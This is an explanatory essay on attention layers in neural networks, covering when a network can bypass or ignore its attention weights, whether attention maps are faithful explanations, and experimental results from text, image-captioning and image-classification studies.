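# Optional and mandatory attention in neural networks: when a network can ignore its attention layer, and what forcing its use does for transparency

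## What does it mean for a network to ignore its attention?

Attention is a technique in which a neural network gives each part of an input a numerical weight and then combines the parts in proportion to their weights. The parts may be the words of a sentence, the regions of a photograph or the segments of a brain recording. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure tunes on examples. Researchers adopted attention because it improved results, first in machine translation, and soon began to use the weights for visualisation too. Because each part of the input has its own weight, the weights can be displayed as an attention map. For a sentence, the map shades the heavily weighted words, and the result looks like a record of what the network relied on.

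A network can compute a full set of attention weights and still ignore them, meaning that its output would be the same under any other weights.

### From scores to a weighted sum

In earlier translation networks, an encoder typically turned the source sentence into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector alone. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that one vector could not hold all the information in a long sentence. Their network keeps a vector for each source word and makes a new mix of these vectors for each word of the translation. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

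*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the same mechanism in a text classifier, where it is easier to follow. Suppose the task is to label a film review as positive or negative. An encoder first turns each position i in the review into a value vector v_i. A scoring function then gives each position a single number e_i. Training tunes this function's parameters together with all the others. The function may be a small neural network, or a simple product between the position's vector and a query, which is another vector representing, for instance, the question in a question-answering task.

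The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts them into weights:

a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + exp(e_2) + … + exp(e_n))

The exponential makes every term positive, and division by the total makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, for example, have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No weight is ever exactly zero, though it can come as close as makes no difference. The layer then returns the weighted sum

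z = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

and a classifier, the last stage, computes the label from z. (Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, stack many such layers and run other paths alongside them, which makes them a harder case.)

The encoder's vector v_i sits at position i, but it seldom describes only the word at that position. Most of the encoders in these text networks were recurrent, meaning they read the text word by word, usually once in each direction, and carried a running memory. Bahdanau and colleagues state that each of their vectors holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its own position. A weight of 0.7 on the word "waste" is therefore a weight on the vector at that position, which may also contain a good deal about the rest of the review.

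### Why the weights look like reasons

The formula for z shows why it is tempting to treat attention weights as an explanation of the output. A position with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, so the output seems not to depend on it. The early plots were also persuasive. When the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues turned "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, the weights for *zone* fell on "Area", two words past "European", where a bilingual reader would put them. Bahdanau and colleagues described such plots as showing which source positions were "considered more important".

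In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to photographs. Their captioning network divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid and computes a new set of 196 weights, one per location, for each word of the caption. They used maps of these weights to visualise what the model "sees" and to get an idea of where the mistakes in wrong captions had come from. At the self-driving company Waymo, Kim and Bansal (2020) had more practical motives in *Attentional Bottleneck*, because passengers have to trust the car and people should be able to anticipate what it will do in most situations. A heat map that highlights the few vehicles that matter in a road scene could help somewhat with both.

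All of this rests on an assumption stated in *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), that the weight at a word is a faithful measure of how important that word was for the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, while a plausible one convinces people, and an explanation can be either without being the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would have had more reason to distrust an unconvincing one.

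Inspecting an attention map more closely does not reveal whether it is a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A map's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would come to rely on the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected how the system worked.

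They conclude that a heat map is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and that it needs testing like any other claim, even when the makers of the design advertise it as interpretable by construction. They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful method, and propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Language researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the attention weights of text classifiers meet any such standard, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

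### Is there a way round the layer?

Whether a network can ignore its attention depends partly on its architecture, which one can inspect before training. A bypass is any path by which information about the input reaches the output without passing through the weighted sum z. Attention is optional in a network with a bypass, because training may produce parameters that send everything useful through the bypass and leave z with no influence. If every path from the input to the output runs through the attention layer, attention is mandatory, and the layer is an attention bottleneck.

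The text classifier of Jain and Wallace computes its label only from z, so its attention is mandatory. The captioning network of Xu and colleagues uses attention for every word, but it sets the decoder's starting memory from the plain average of all the image vectors. Some information about the picture therefore reaches the decoder unweighted, which makes the attention optional by the strict definition. Attention can also be mandatory for one input but not others. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built networks that play Atari games and receive the screen image only through attention, while the previous action and reward bypass it. Even so, they caution that the attention maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story" of a decision.

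Attention is "optional" if the network's design lets information bypass the attention layer. Such a network may well still learn to depend heavily on its attention, and we can't tell whether it has from the wiring diagram alone.

### Three networks with the same map

A made-up example shows what the wiring can and cannot guarantee. Three trained networks receive the same input, which has three positions. All three produce the attention map (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the score 1.3, where a positive score means a favourable review, so an observer who sees only the map and the score cannot tell the networks apart.

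Let the classifier be of the simplest kind, which multiplies each entry of z by a fixed number and adds up the results. With such a linear classifier it makes no difference whether one mixes the vectors first and classifies afterwards, or applies the classifier to each value vector separately and then mixes the results. Call the number that the classifier computes from v_i alone its reading at that position, r_i. Then

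score = a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2 + a_3 r_3

In network A the readings are +2, 0 and −1, so the score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.3. In network B the reading is 1.3 at every position, so the score is also 1.3 because the weights sum to one. In network C a bypass supplies the whole 1.3, and the classifier multiplies z by zero.

We can replace the weights with uniform ones, a third for each position, and change nothing else. We could also go further and put all the weight on the third position, which the map marks as the least important.

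| Network | Source of the score | Original weights | Uniform weights | All weight on position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | readings of +2, 0 and −1 | 1.3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| B | a reading of 1.3 everywhere | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| C | the bypass | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The map accounts for the output only in A. Uniform weights there reduce the score to about a quarter of its value, and putting all the weight on the third position changes the review's classification from favourable to unfavourable. Even in A, the map is only half of the explanation, because each weight multiplies a reading. The second position has twice the weight of the third but contributes nothing, while the third lowers the score by 0.1.

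A designer can prevent what happens in network C by removing the bypass, but that is not enough to make the attention map mean what it appears to mean. In network B, everything the classifier receives has passed through the attention layer, and the weights are still irrelevant. The vectors at all positions give the classifier the same reading, so moving weight among them changes nothing, even if they differ in ways that don't affect the reading. This can plausibly happen when the encoder spreads information along the whole sentence. Once every vector holds a summary of the review, every vector can also hold the verdict, and the attention layer then only averages several copies of a decision the encoder has already made.

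Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, give some reason to think that such toy cases have real counterparts. They studied classification tasks in which the right answer depends on one small segment of the input, so there is a correct place for the attention weights to fall. They identified several ways an attention model can be accurate but not interpretable, and showed that training does produce such models.

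### Unused attention and dispensable attention

A trained network ignores its attention when one can change the attention weights without changing the output. This is true of both B and C. In real networks it is usually a matter of degree, and a film review from Jain and Wallace gives an idea of how little can depend on the weights. Their classifier put a heavy weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights at random among the words changed the output by a median of 0.006, and a set of weights constructed to favour "was" gave 0.01 again. The attention in this example may matter somewhat more than the median suggests, because a probability this close to zero barely moves even when the score behind it does. A fall in that score from −4.6 to −5.5 changes the probability by only 0.006.

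Attention is dispensable when a network retrained without learned attention weights performs about as well. A separate test trains a second network from the start with its attention weights fixed, so that its encoder and classifier can adapt to the lack of learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, ran this test on the same family of text classifiers, with the weights frozen to uniform. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform ones. On hospital discharge summaries, where the task was to detect a diabetes diagnosis, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The architecture was the same in both cases, so whether attention is dispensable depends on the task as well as the design.

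They dropped the news articles from their further experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a sensible rule for choosing test cases, but it goes too far as a general principle, as network A shows. Suppose we retrain A with uniform weights and its encoder learns readings of 4.2, 0 and −0.3 for the same input. Their plain average is 1.3. The encoder has built the weighting into the vectors, so the new network does the same job as the old one. Attention in A was therefore dispensable all along, but the original A did use its weights, and its map was evidence about how that network arrived at its score.

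The mismatch can also run the other way. Tutek and Šnajder describe attention in recurrent text classifiers as an integral part of training, but say its weights have no great effect on the decision once training is over. If so, the finished network can barely use the weights because of an encoder that they helped shape during training.

Dispensable attention still appears in recent work. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding*, examined two networks that classify recordings of electrical brain activity by taking weighted averages over segments of the signal. The learned weights stayed close to uniform, and fixing them at exactly uniform in both training and evaluation changed the mean scores on three benchmarks by at most 0.36 points out of 100. The weights stayed close to uniform partly because the scoring functions in these networks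 have a limited range, and softmax turns small differences between scores into small differences between weights. If two scores can differ by no more than 1, for instance, neither weight can be more than about 2.7 times the other. But settings that allowed sharper weights brought no consistent benefit, at least with the short sequences and small datasets of these tasks.

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports a more drastic experiment, which froze the parameters of the attention layers at their random starting values and trained the encoder and the rest of the network from scratch. The attention weights could still vary with the input, but the parameters that produced them were never trained. Accuracy hardly changed on most tasks and even rose on some, including CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The exception was Pathfinder, a task of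 deciding whether a line connects two points in an image. The paper's explanation is that training on labels alone makes poor use of the attention parameters, and a short round of pretraining did improve results. When a network can do without its attention layer, the reason may therefore be that the training procedure failed to train that layer, and the same layer could become useful under a different procedure.

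## Which designs leave a way round attention, and which close it?

### The path test

Attention is optional if some part of the input can reach the output without passing through the attention-weighted sum z; otherwise it is mandatory. One can check this by drawing the network's computation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate result and an arrow from each node to every later result computed directly from it. If a path from input to output remains after one deletes the node for z, the network has a bypass.

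The node to delete is the weighted sum, z, because deleting only the weights would leave the value vectors in place. In Jain and Wallace's text classifier, the words of a review affect the output through both the value vectors and the scores, but both routes run through z, so deleting it cuts both. One also has to trace every input all the way to the output. The bypass in Xu and colleagues' captioning network, for instance, runs through the decoder's starting memory, so a diagram of any single step doesn't show it.

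In networks that multiply features by an attention map without summing over positions, the product is the node to delete when checking for a bypass. A plus sign in a layer's formula is a good place to look for one, because a layer that returns x plus an attention-weighted version of x still passes x on when the attention part is removed. The residual connections in transformers have this form.

### Why training uses a bypass that works early

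Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss (a measure of the network's error) changes with that parameter. Take a classifier with two possible labels whose score is b + t, where b comes from the bypass and t from the attention layer. It converts the score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + t))). With the usual cross-entropy loss, and for an example whose correct label is the positive one, the gradient for any parameter θ in the attention branch is

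(p − 1) × (rate at which t changes with θ)

The factor p − 1 is the error term, and it also appears in the gradients of the bypass. At the start of training the score is about 0, so p is 0.5 and the error term is −0.5. If the bypass quickly learns to contribute a score of 3, p rises to 0.95 and the error term shrinks to −0.047, about a tenth of its starting size. At a score of 5, it is about 1/75 of its starting size. The attention branch may have learned nothing by then, but its training on this example has nearly stopped because the network as a whole is already right.

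The attention scores can receive an even weaker signal. If r_i is the classifier's reading at position i, t changes with the score e_i at the rate a_i (r_i − t). The readings depend on the parameters the classifier applies to z. If those parameters are still tiny when the bypass takes over, the readings and the differences between them are all close to zero. The gradient for e_i is then a product of two small numbers, and the attention weights stay roughly as the random initialization set them.

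Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, made the same argument for networks with a separate encoder for each kind of input, such as sound and video, and a linear classifier that adds up their contributions. During training, the encoders affect each other only through the error term. In VGGSound, a dataset where sound tends to be more informative, they froze the visual encoder of a jointly trained network and trained a new classifier on top of it. This combination did worse than a visual network trained alone. They then weakened the dominant input during training, either by randomly dropping its features or by scaling down its gradients, and both changes markedly improved the visual encoder. These interventions are better evidence than the comparison because they change the supposed cause and the effect changes too.

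A network can similarly neglect one feature of a single input in favour of another. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which named this effect "gradient starvation", a network trained on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures classified them by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved that, in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the fully trained network's response to the other. Because this result describes the end point of training, training for longer doesn't help. In a small experiment with an ordinary two-layer network, longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers all failed to make the network use the neglected feature.

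None of these experiments involved a bypass around an attention layer, so applying their results to one is an inference, although a good one where the outputs of the bypass and the attention layer are simply added together. The error term shrinks only on examples that the bypass gets right, so attention can still learn from the others and may end up specialising in hard cases. If attention learns first, the bypass is the branch left with little gradient to learn from. Which branch gets ahead early may therefore matter a lot. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used pairs of camera views, where neither source is more informative, and still found that the initial phase of training affected whether a network learned to combine them. Rebalancing the gradients may not fully undo the effects of one branch's early lead, according to theoretical work cited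 in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026).

### Image classifiers with a bypass

Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Branch Network*, divide an ordinary image classifier into a lower and an upper part. The lower part turns the picture into features g, a vector at each location of a grid. A side branch computes an attention map M from these features, with a number between 0 and 1 at each location. (The numbers need not sum to one, so every location could get 0.9.) The upper part then classifies the picture from modified features g′, for which the paper compares two formulas:

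g′ = M × g

g′ = (1 + M) × g

The default formula, (1 + M) × g, contains a bypass. It equals g + M × g, so the features g would still get through if the term M × g were removed. A map of zeros leaves the features unchanged and a map of ones doubles them, so the map can amplify a location but can't suppress it. Even a location that looks completely dark on the map gets at least half the multiplier of the brightest one. If the formula were M × g, a zero would remove the location altogether.

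The bypass made little difference to accuracy. Fukui and colleagues tested both formulas on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using networks of five depths. The average error was 27.5% without attention, 26.3% with M × g and 26.2% with (1 + M) × g. The bypass lowered the error at four depths, by 0.15 to 0.46 percentage points, and raised it at the fifth by 0.76. Differences this small and inconsistent could well be noise.

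Their side branch also has its own classifier and its own loss, which training adds to the main loss. This directly addresses the shrinking gradient, because the branch keeps learning from its own errors however good the main prediction becomes. But it also makes a sensible-looking map weaker evidence that the network uses the map. The branch's own loss trains the class-by-class maps from which it assembles M, so M could plausibly highlight the right objects even if the upper part made little use of it. In one picture containing both a terrier and a seat belt, the map highlighted both objects while the network gave "Australian terrier" a probability of 0.99, so the map doesn't show what ruled out the seat belt.

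In *Attend and Rectify*, Rodríguez, Gonfaus and colleagues (2018) keep the original network's prediction and add attention-based predictions to correct it. They attach attention modules at several depths. Each module computes class scores at every location and averages them with attention weights, which gives a complete prediction of its own. Gates, which are positive numbers that sum to one, then mix the predictions:

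output = gate_0 × original prediction + gate_1 × prediction of module 1 + … + gate_n × prediction of module n

The network computes the gates for each picture from its last layer of features. Attention is optional because the original prediction remains if we delete the attention-based ones. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that setting gate_0 to one and the others to zero restores the original model. By their formulas, though, the trained gates can't reach those values, because the scores behind them lie between −1 and 1. With three modules, gate_0 must fall between about 0.04 and 0.71. A module can still become irrelevant by giving every class the same score.

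One of their experiments bears on whether attention contributes anything in this design. They stopped gradients from flowing out of the attention modules into the original network, so the modules could use its features but no longer shape them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 0.4 points but stayed higher than without attention. However, attention had reduced the strongest network's error by only about half a point, from 18.30% to 17.82%. If the experiment used that network, stopping the gradients removed most of the gain, so much of the benefit may have come from the extra training signal. They fairly note that some loss was to be expected anyway, since the features were no longer adapting to the modules.

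### A captioner with a fallback

A captioning network must produce words such as "of", for which no region of the picture is the right place to put the weights. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, gave the network an alternative to the picture. Their decoder is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. At each step it computes attention weights over 49 image regions and a weighted sum c of the region vectors. It also extracts a vector s from its memory, which they call the visual sentinel. The sentinel competes with the image regions in the same softmax and receives a weight β. The mixture is

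m = β s + (1 − β) c

and the network predicts the next word from m + h, where h is the decoder's current state. They report 1 − β as the word's "visual grounding probability".

The sentinel raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 1.029 to 1.085 on the COCO image collection and from 0.493 to 0.531 on Flickr30k. The gate values mostly make sense. "Red", "doughnuts" and "snowboard" had grounding values above 0.9, while "of" had a low one. The word "a" usually scored high at the beginning of a caption, where the choice of word depends on whether the picture shows one object or several, and much lower in "on a table". "Phone" scored relatively low because it often follows "cell".

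The network can still use the picture to produce a word when β is near one. The LSTM receives the average of all the image regions as part of its input at every step, so both the state h and the sentinel can contain information about the picture. The state h also enters the prediction directly, outside the gate. With β at exactly one, the network makes no use of the attended regions at that step, but its prediction might still use information from the average, such as that the picture shows a kitchen.

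### Does it help to see the gate?

Unlike a hidden bypass, a gate gives an observer a number for each input. The sentinel also prevents one kind of misleading attention map. Without it, the weights over the image must sum to one even for the word "of", and Lu and colleagues found them spread around the edges of the picture. With it, the network can give the whole picture a low weight for that word, and a display that takes β into account will be faint, as it should be.

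How informative a gate's value is depends on what passes through the gate. In *Attend and Rectify*, both the original prediction and the corrections pass through it. In the captioner, the hidden state h bypasses the gate, so 1 − β doesn't measure how much the picture mattered. The Attention Branch Network's bypass has no gate, only a fixed coefficient of one.

Gate values can also mislead when the readings they multiply differ in scale. Suppose a gate gives attention 0.9 and the bypass 0.1, but attention's reading is 0.2 and the bypass's is 20. The score is 0.18 + 2 = 2.18, and over 90% of it comes from the bypass. Anyone who sees only the gates would think most of it came from attention. Displaying each gate multiplied by its reading would fix this, at least where the score is the sum of these products.

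So a visible gate makes optional attention more transparent than a hidden bypass, provided that one also checks what goes round the gate and what the gate multiplies. The gate also matters for reading attention maps. When *Attend and Rectify* was applied to recognising gender from photographs of faces, the attention masks fell on the ears, and Rodríguez and colleagues suggested that the model was possibly looking for earrings. One would want to know how much the attention module contributed to the answer before asking why it put its weight on the ears.

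### Making the weighted sum the only input

Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, removed the bypass from image classifiers. An ordinary convolutional network turns a picture into local vectors, each describing a region, and later layers condense these into one global vector g for the whole picture. A classifier then computes the label from g. In their design g no longer goes to the classifier, and its remaining job is to set the attention weights:

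1. The network computes the local vectors v_1, …, v_n at an intermediate layer and continues through its later layers to g.
2. It scores each local vector against g. In one version the score is the dot product v_i · g, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.
3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights a_i.
4. The network forms the sum z = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n.
5. The classifier receives z in place of g.

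They also built versions that do this at two or three layers and join the sums into one longer vector. Attention is mandatory under the path test because the picture reaches the classifier only through the weighted sums, and deleting them would disconnect the two. Kim and Bansal's driving model for Waymo imposes a similar restriction.

With the dot product, g still affects the output through the weights, so information could leak through them. Jetley and colleagues showed how much g can steer the weights. They took g from a picture with one clear object in the centre and used it to score the local vectors of a more cluttered picture. The weights rose around the related object.

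Their other scoring formula is u · (v_i + g), where u is a learned vector. In this version, swapping g had no effect on the map. They observed that the numbers in g were often about a hundred times smaller than those in the local vectors, so changing g had little impact. A simpler explanation is that the formula expands to u · v_i + u · g, and u · g is the same at every position. Adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so g cancels out whatever its size. The classification loss therefore sends no gradient to the layers that only compute g. Those layers would stay untrained while weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, shrinks them, which may be why g was so small. The network can still produce good maps, because u can learn what objects in general look like, but the image as a whole no longer guides the attention weights. Most of the paper's reported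 results come from this version.

The results were strong for VGG, an older type of network, and mixed for ResNet. The transfer columns below show how well a simple classifier labelled new kinds of pictures using features from a network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network | CIFAR-100 error, % | Caltech-101 (objects), accuracy % | Event-8 (sports), accuracy % | Scene-67 (indoor scenes), accuracy % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
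| VGG | 30.62 | 54.20 | 57.05 | 16.73 |
| VGG, attention at two layers | 23.19 | 74.40 | 80.24 | 30.53 |
| VGG, attention at three layers | 22.97 | 75.39 | 82.08 | 33.72 |
| ResNet-164 | 25.34 | 73.62 | 75.10 | 29.89 |
| ResNet-164, attention at two layers | about 26.8 | 79.17 | 83.67 | 34.39 |

The VGG improvement can't all be credited to mandatory attention, because the attention networks also have two more convolutional layers than plain VGG and keep their feature maps at a higher resolution for longer. In the transfer tests, they also supply features from several depths, while the plain networks supply only the deepest features. ResNet, which already has connections that carry earlier features forward, lost about 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 when the attention layers were added. Jetley and colleagues suggest that these connections may do a similar job to the attention layers, which would make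 the layers unnecessary for accuracy, though still needed to produce attention maps.

To test whether the maps fall on the right object, they also converted the maps into outlines, without training the network on outlines, and scored their overlap with the true ones out of 100. The three-layer VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 48 on airplanes, 61 on cars and 41 on horses. An earlier method that derives its maps from the activations of a VGG scored 10, 20 and 30 respectively, and the best methods that segment a group of pictures jointly scored 59, 69 and 54. The three-layer VGG's results are good for a by-product of classification, but they are limited evidence of transparency, because a map can match a horse's outline perfectly even if the network recognised the horse by the grass around it. Mandatory attention makes this less likely if each local vector describes only its own region, but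 the overlap score doesn't test whether it does.

Rodríguez and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the designs, since they added both to the same kind of base network, a wide ResNet with 40 layers. On CIFAR-100 the plain network had an error of 18.30%, the mandatory design of Jetley and colleagues 19.20%, and their own gated design 17.82%. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 3.80%, 3.90% and 3.46%. With a shallower base network of 28 layers, the mandatory design's error on CIFAR-100 was 1.15 or 1.95 points higher than the plain network's, depending on the training settings. The differences on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and in one of the 28-layer comparisons the mandatory design had a lower error than the plain network, 3.60% against 3.89%. However, Rodríguez and colleagues were testing a competitor's design against their own, and the two differ in more than the bypass.

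They also tried blocking the gradients from the attention layers in the mandatory design, but training failed to converge. They attribute this to the classifier working directly on intermediate features, which keep shifting during training. A more basic problem is that the loss reaches the base network only through the attention layers, so blocking those gradients would leave the base network with nothing to learn from. In normal training, having only this path is an advantage, because the error term cannot become small before the attention path has learned to predict. The starvation argument therefore no longer applies to the attention layer as a whole.

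### Attention that is mandatory for one input

When a network has several inputs, the path test can give a different answer for each. In the game-playing networks of Mott and colleagues, for example, attention is mandatory only for the screen. The captioner with the sentinel would work similarly if we stopped feeding the average image vector to the LSTM. The attended regions don't feed back into the LSTM, so at each step the picture itself could reach the next word only through attention. The preceding words could still bypass attention through h.

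That route can also carry information about the picture. When the network writes a caption, attention to the picture may produce "cell", which then makes "phone" nearly certain. The visual evidence for "phone" passed through the attention layer one step earlier, so the attention map for "phone" may not show it. During training, the preceding words come from a caption that a person wrote, so the information they carry about the picture has never passed through the network's attention.

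In such a network, the attention map can at best show where in the picture the information came from, not how much the decision depended on the picture rather than on inputs that bypass the attention layer. If those other inputs predict well early in training, the gradient argument suggests that the network may learn to use little information from the picture, even though all the information it does use from the picture passes through attention.

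Models that handle both text and images show something similar. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that the longer a model trained on text alone before training on both, the smaller the share of attention text positions later gave to the image, particularly in the middle and deep layers. This isn't a clear case of a bypass, because the model also uses attention for text, and a small share of attention doesn't prove that the image had little influence. But the parts of the model that process images also became less active, which is consistent with the model relying less on the image. The paper suggests this may partly explain why some powerful models still make elementary visual errors.

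## If everything must pass through attention, can the weights still be irrelevant?

The weights can still be irrelevant, as network B showed in the earlier example. The same question came up about real networks in the 2019 dispute. Jain and Wallace's text classifier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter copied for their reply, has no path around attention, so when the weights turned out to matter little, neither side could explain this by a bypass.

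### When does a change of weights change the score?

With a linear classifier, the score is the weighted average of the readings r_i, plus a constant we can ignore. If we replace the weights a_i with a′_i and leave the value vectors alone, the score changes by

(a′_1 − a_1) r_1 + (a′_2 − a_2) r_2 + … + (a′_n − a_n) r_n

Both sets of weights sum to one, so the differences in brackets sum to zero, and subtracting the same number from every reading leaves the total as it was. If all the readings are equal, we can subtract their common value and every term vanishes. The positions are then interchangeable, as they are in network B. If the readings are merely close, subtracting the midpoint between the highest and the lowest gives a limit:

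size of the change ≤ (highest reading − lowest reading) × share of the weight that moved

With readings between 1.2 and 1.4, for instance, no set of weights can move the score by more than 0.2.

The same algebra covers the removal of a single position. Suppose we set the weight a_k to zero and scale up the others so that they sum to one again. The score s then changes by

a_k (s − r_k) / (1 − a_k)

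A position can therefore hold most of the attention weight and still be removed without affecting the result, if the score read from it is close to the score the network already had.

### How a recurrent encoder makes positions interchangeable

The main encoder in these experiments was a bidirectional LSTM. The value vector at each position joins two hidden states, one computed by reading from the start of the text to that position and the other by reading from the end back to it.

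Suppose that "waste" is the only word in a film review that indicates sentiment, and that each memory adds −5 to the classifier's score once it has processed that word. At "waste" itself, both memories have processed it, so the score is −10. At every other position, exactly one has, so the score is −5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.007 that the review is positive, so moving all the attention weight from "waste" to "was" would barely change the output. The prediction would still be due to "waste", but the attention map would highlight "was".

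We can make the difference between weight on a position and weight on its word precise by asking how the score responds to a small change in word i while the attention weights stay fixed:

effect of word i = a_1 × (effect of word i on r_1) + … + a_n × (effect of word i on r_n)

If the encoder processes each word separately, word i affects only r_i, so only one term remains, and it has a_i as a factor. With a recurrent encoder, all n terms can contribute, so a word whose own attention weight is almost zero can still influence the output through other positions.

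Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each test text by attention weight and again by this kind of gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word on its own. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other with the recurrent encoder, compared with about 0.65 with the simpler one.

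Part of this gap is built in, because a_i is a factor of the gradient with the simple encoder. But Jain and Wallace also deleted words one at a time and reran the whole network, including attention, and the simple encoder again did better, by about 0.375 on average. They hypothesized that mixing by the encoder explains these results.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this more directly. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and reviews by rating, using three designs. One had a recurrent encoder, one had an encoder that combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side, and one had no encoder. They then removed positions from the weighted sum, starting with the heaviest and rescaling the remaining weights each time, until the predicted label changed. With the recurrent encoder and attention over every word, they often had to remove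 a large share of the positions. The label changed after far fewer removals with the encoder limited to neighbours, and after fewer still with no encoder. On Amazon reviews with no encoder, at most 12.4% of the texts needed more than half of their positions removed under any of the four removal orders tested.

Repetition in the texts can't explain the differences between encoders, since the texts were the same. A review with six complaints would keep its label after losing one under any encoder. A better alternative explanation is that the networks without an encoder were less sure of their answers. They were 3.2 to 6.4 points less accurate than the recurrent ones, and removing positions in random order mostly changed their labels sooner too. This may account for some of the difference, but mixing remains the more natural explanation for most of it, especially as the neighbours-only networks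 lost just 0.9 to 2.4 points of accuracy.

### Shuffled, searched-for and erased weights

Jain and Wallace's shuffling test keeps the value vectors of a text fixed, reassigns its attention weights at random 100 times and records the median change in the output. The algebra helps to interpret it. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score is the plain average of the readings, r̄, which is also the score under uniform weights. The variance of the shuffled score around this average is

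[(a_1 − 1/n)² + … + (a_n − 1/n)²] × [(r_1 − r̄)² + … + (r_n − r̄)²] / (n − 1)

A small change can mean either that the weights were already nearly uniform, which would be uninteresting, or that the readings were similar. To separate the two cases, Jain and Wallace plotted the change against the largest weight in each text. In many texts, one weight was very large, yet shuffling hardly changed the output. The clearest exception was the hospital task, where shuffling altered the output for patients with diabetes. They conjecture that a few words in these records are nearly conclusive, so the prediction falls when those words lose their weight.

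In the other test, an optimiser looked for weights for each text that were as different as possible from the learned ones but kept the output within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 in question answering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 0.69 when they don't overlap, often came close to 0.69. The tolerance is loose for confident predictions. For a review with a 0.01 probability of being positive, any score below about −3.9 passes.

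Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments give slightly more support to the view that attention weights matter. Removing the position with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the effects were often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In networks whose final attention layer weighted sentences, usually ten or fewer, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the predicted label unchanged in at least 84% of test documents on every dataset.

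They also tried removing positions in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to a_i is the reading r_i, so this order ranks positions roughly by how strongly their vectors favour the chosen label over the others, regardless of their weights. In every network with an encoder, the number of texts where the gradient order changed the label faster was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well or better. Ranking by the gradient times the weight often worked best, as expected, since the score is a sum of these products. An attention map shows only the weights, which appear to be less informative than the gradients with mixing encoders.

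### Wiegreffe and Pinter's replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison of rankings convincing. They objected to the shuffled and searched-for weights, arguing mainly that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". A trained scoring function produces the weights, and its parameters were trained together with those of the encoder and the classifier. Weights that an experimenter inserts don't come from such a function, so Jain and Wallace had not shown that any network would produce the alternative weights.

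This objection is true, but its importance depends on the question. Testing whether a given output depended on the weights requires changing them while keeping everything else fixed. The new z is still an average of the same value vectors, and a linear classifier treats it like any other average, so there is little reason to dismiss the result as an artefact. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the same architecture could have learned a different attention map, because parameters that produce such a map might not exist. Jain and Wallace concede that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the scoring function.

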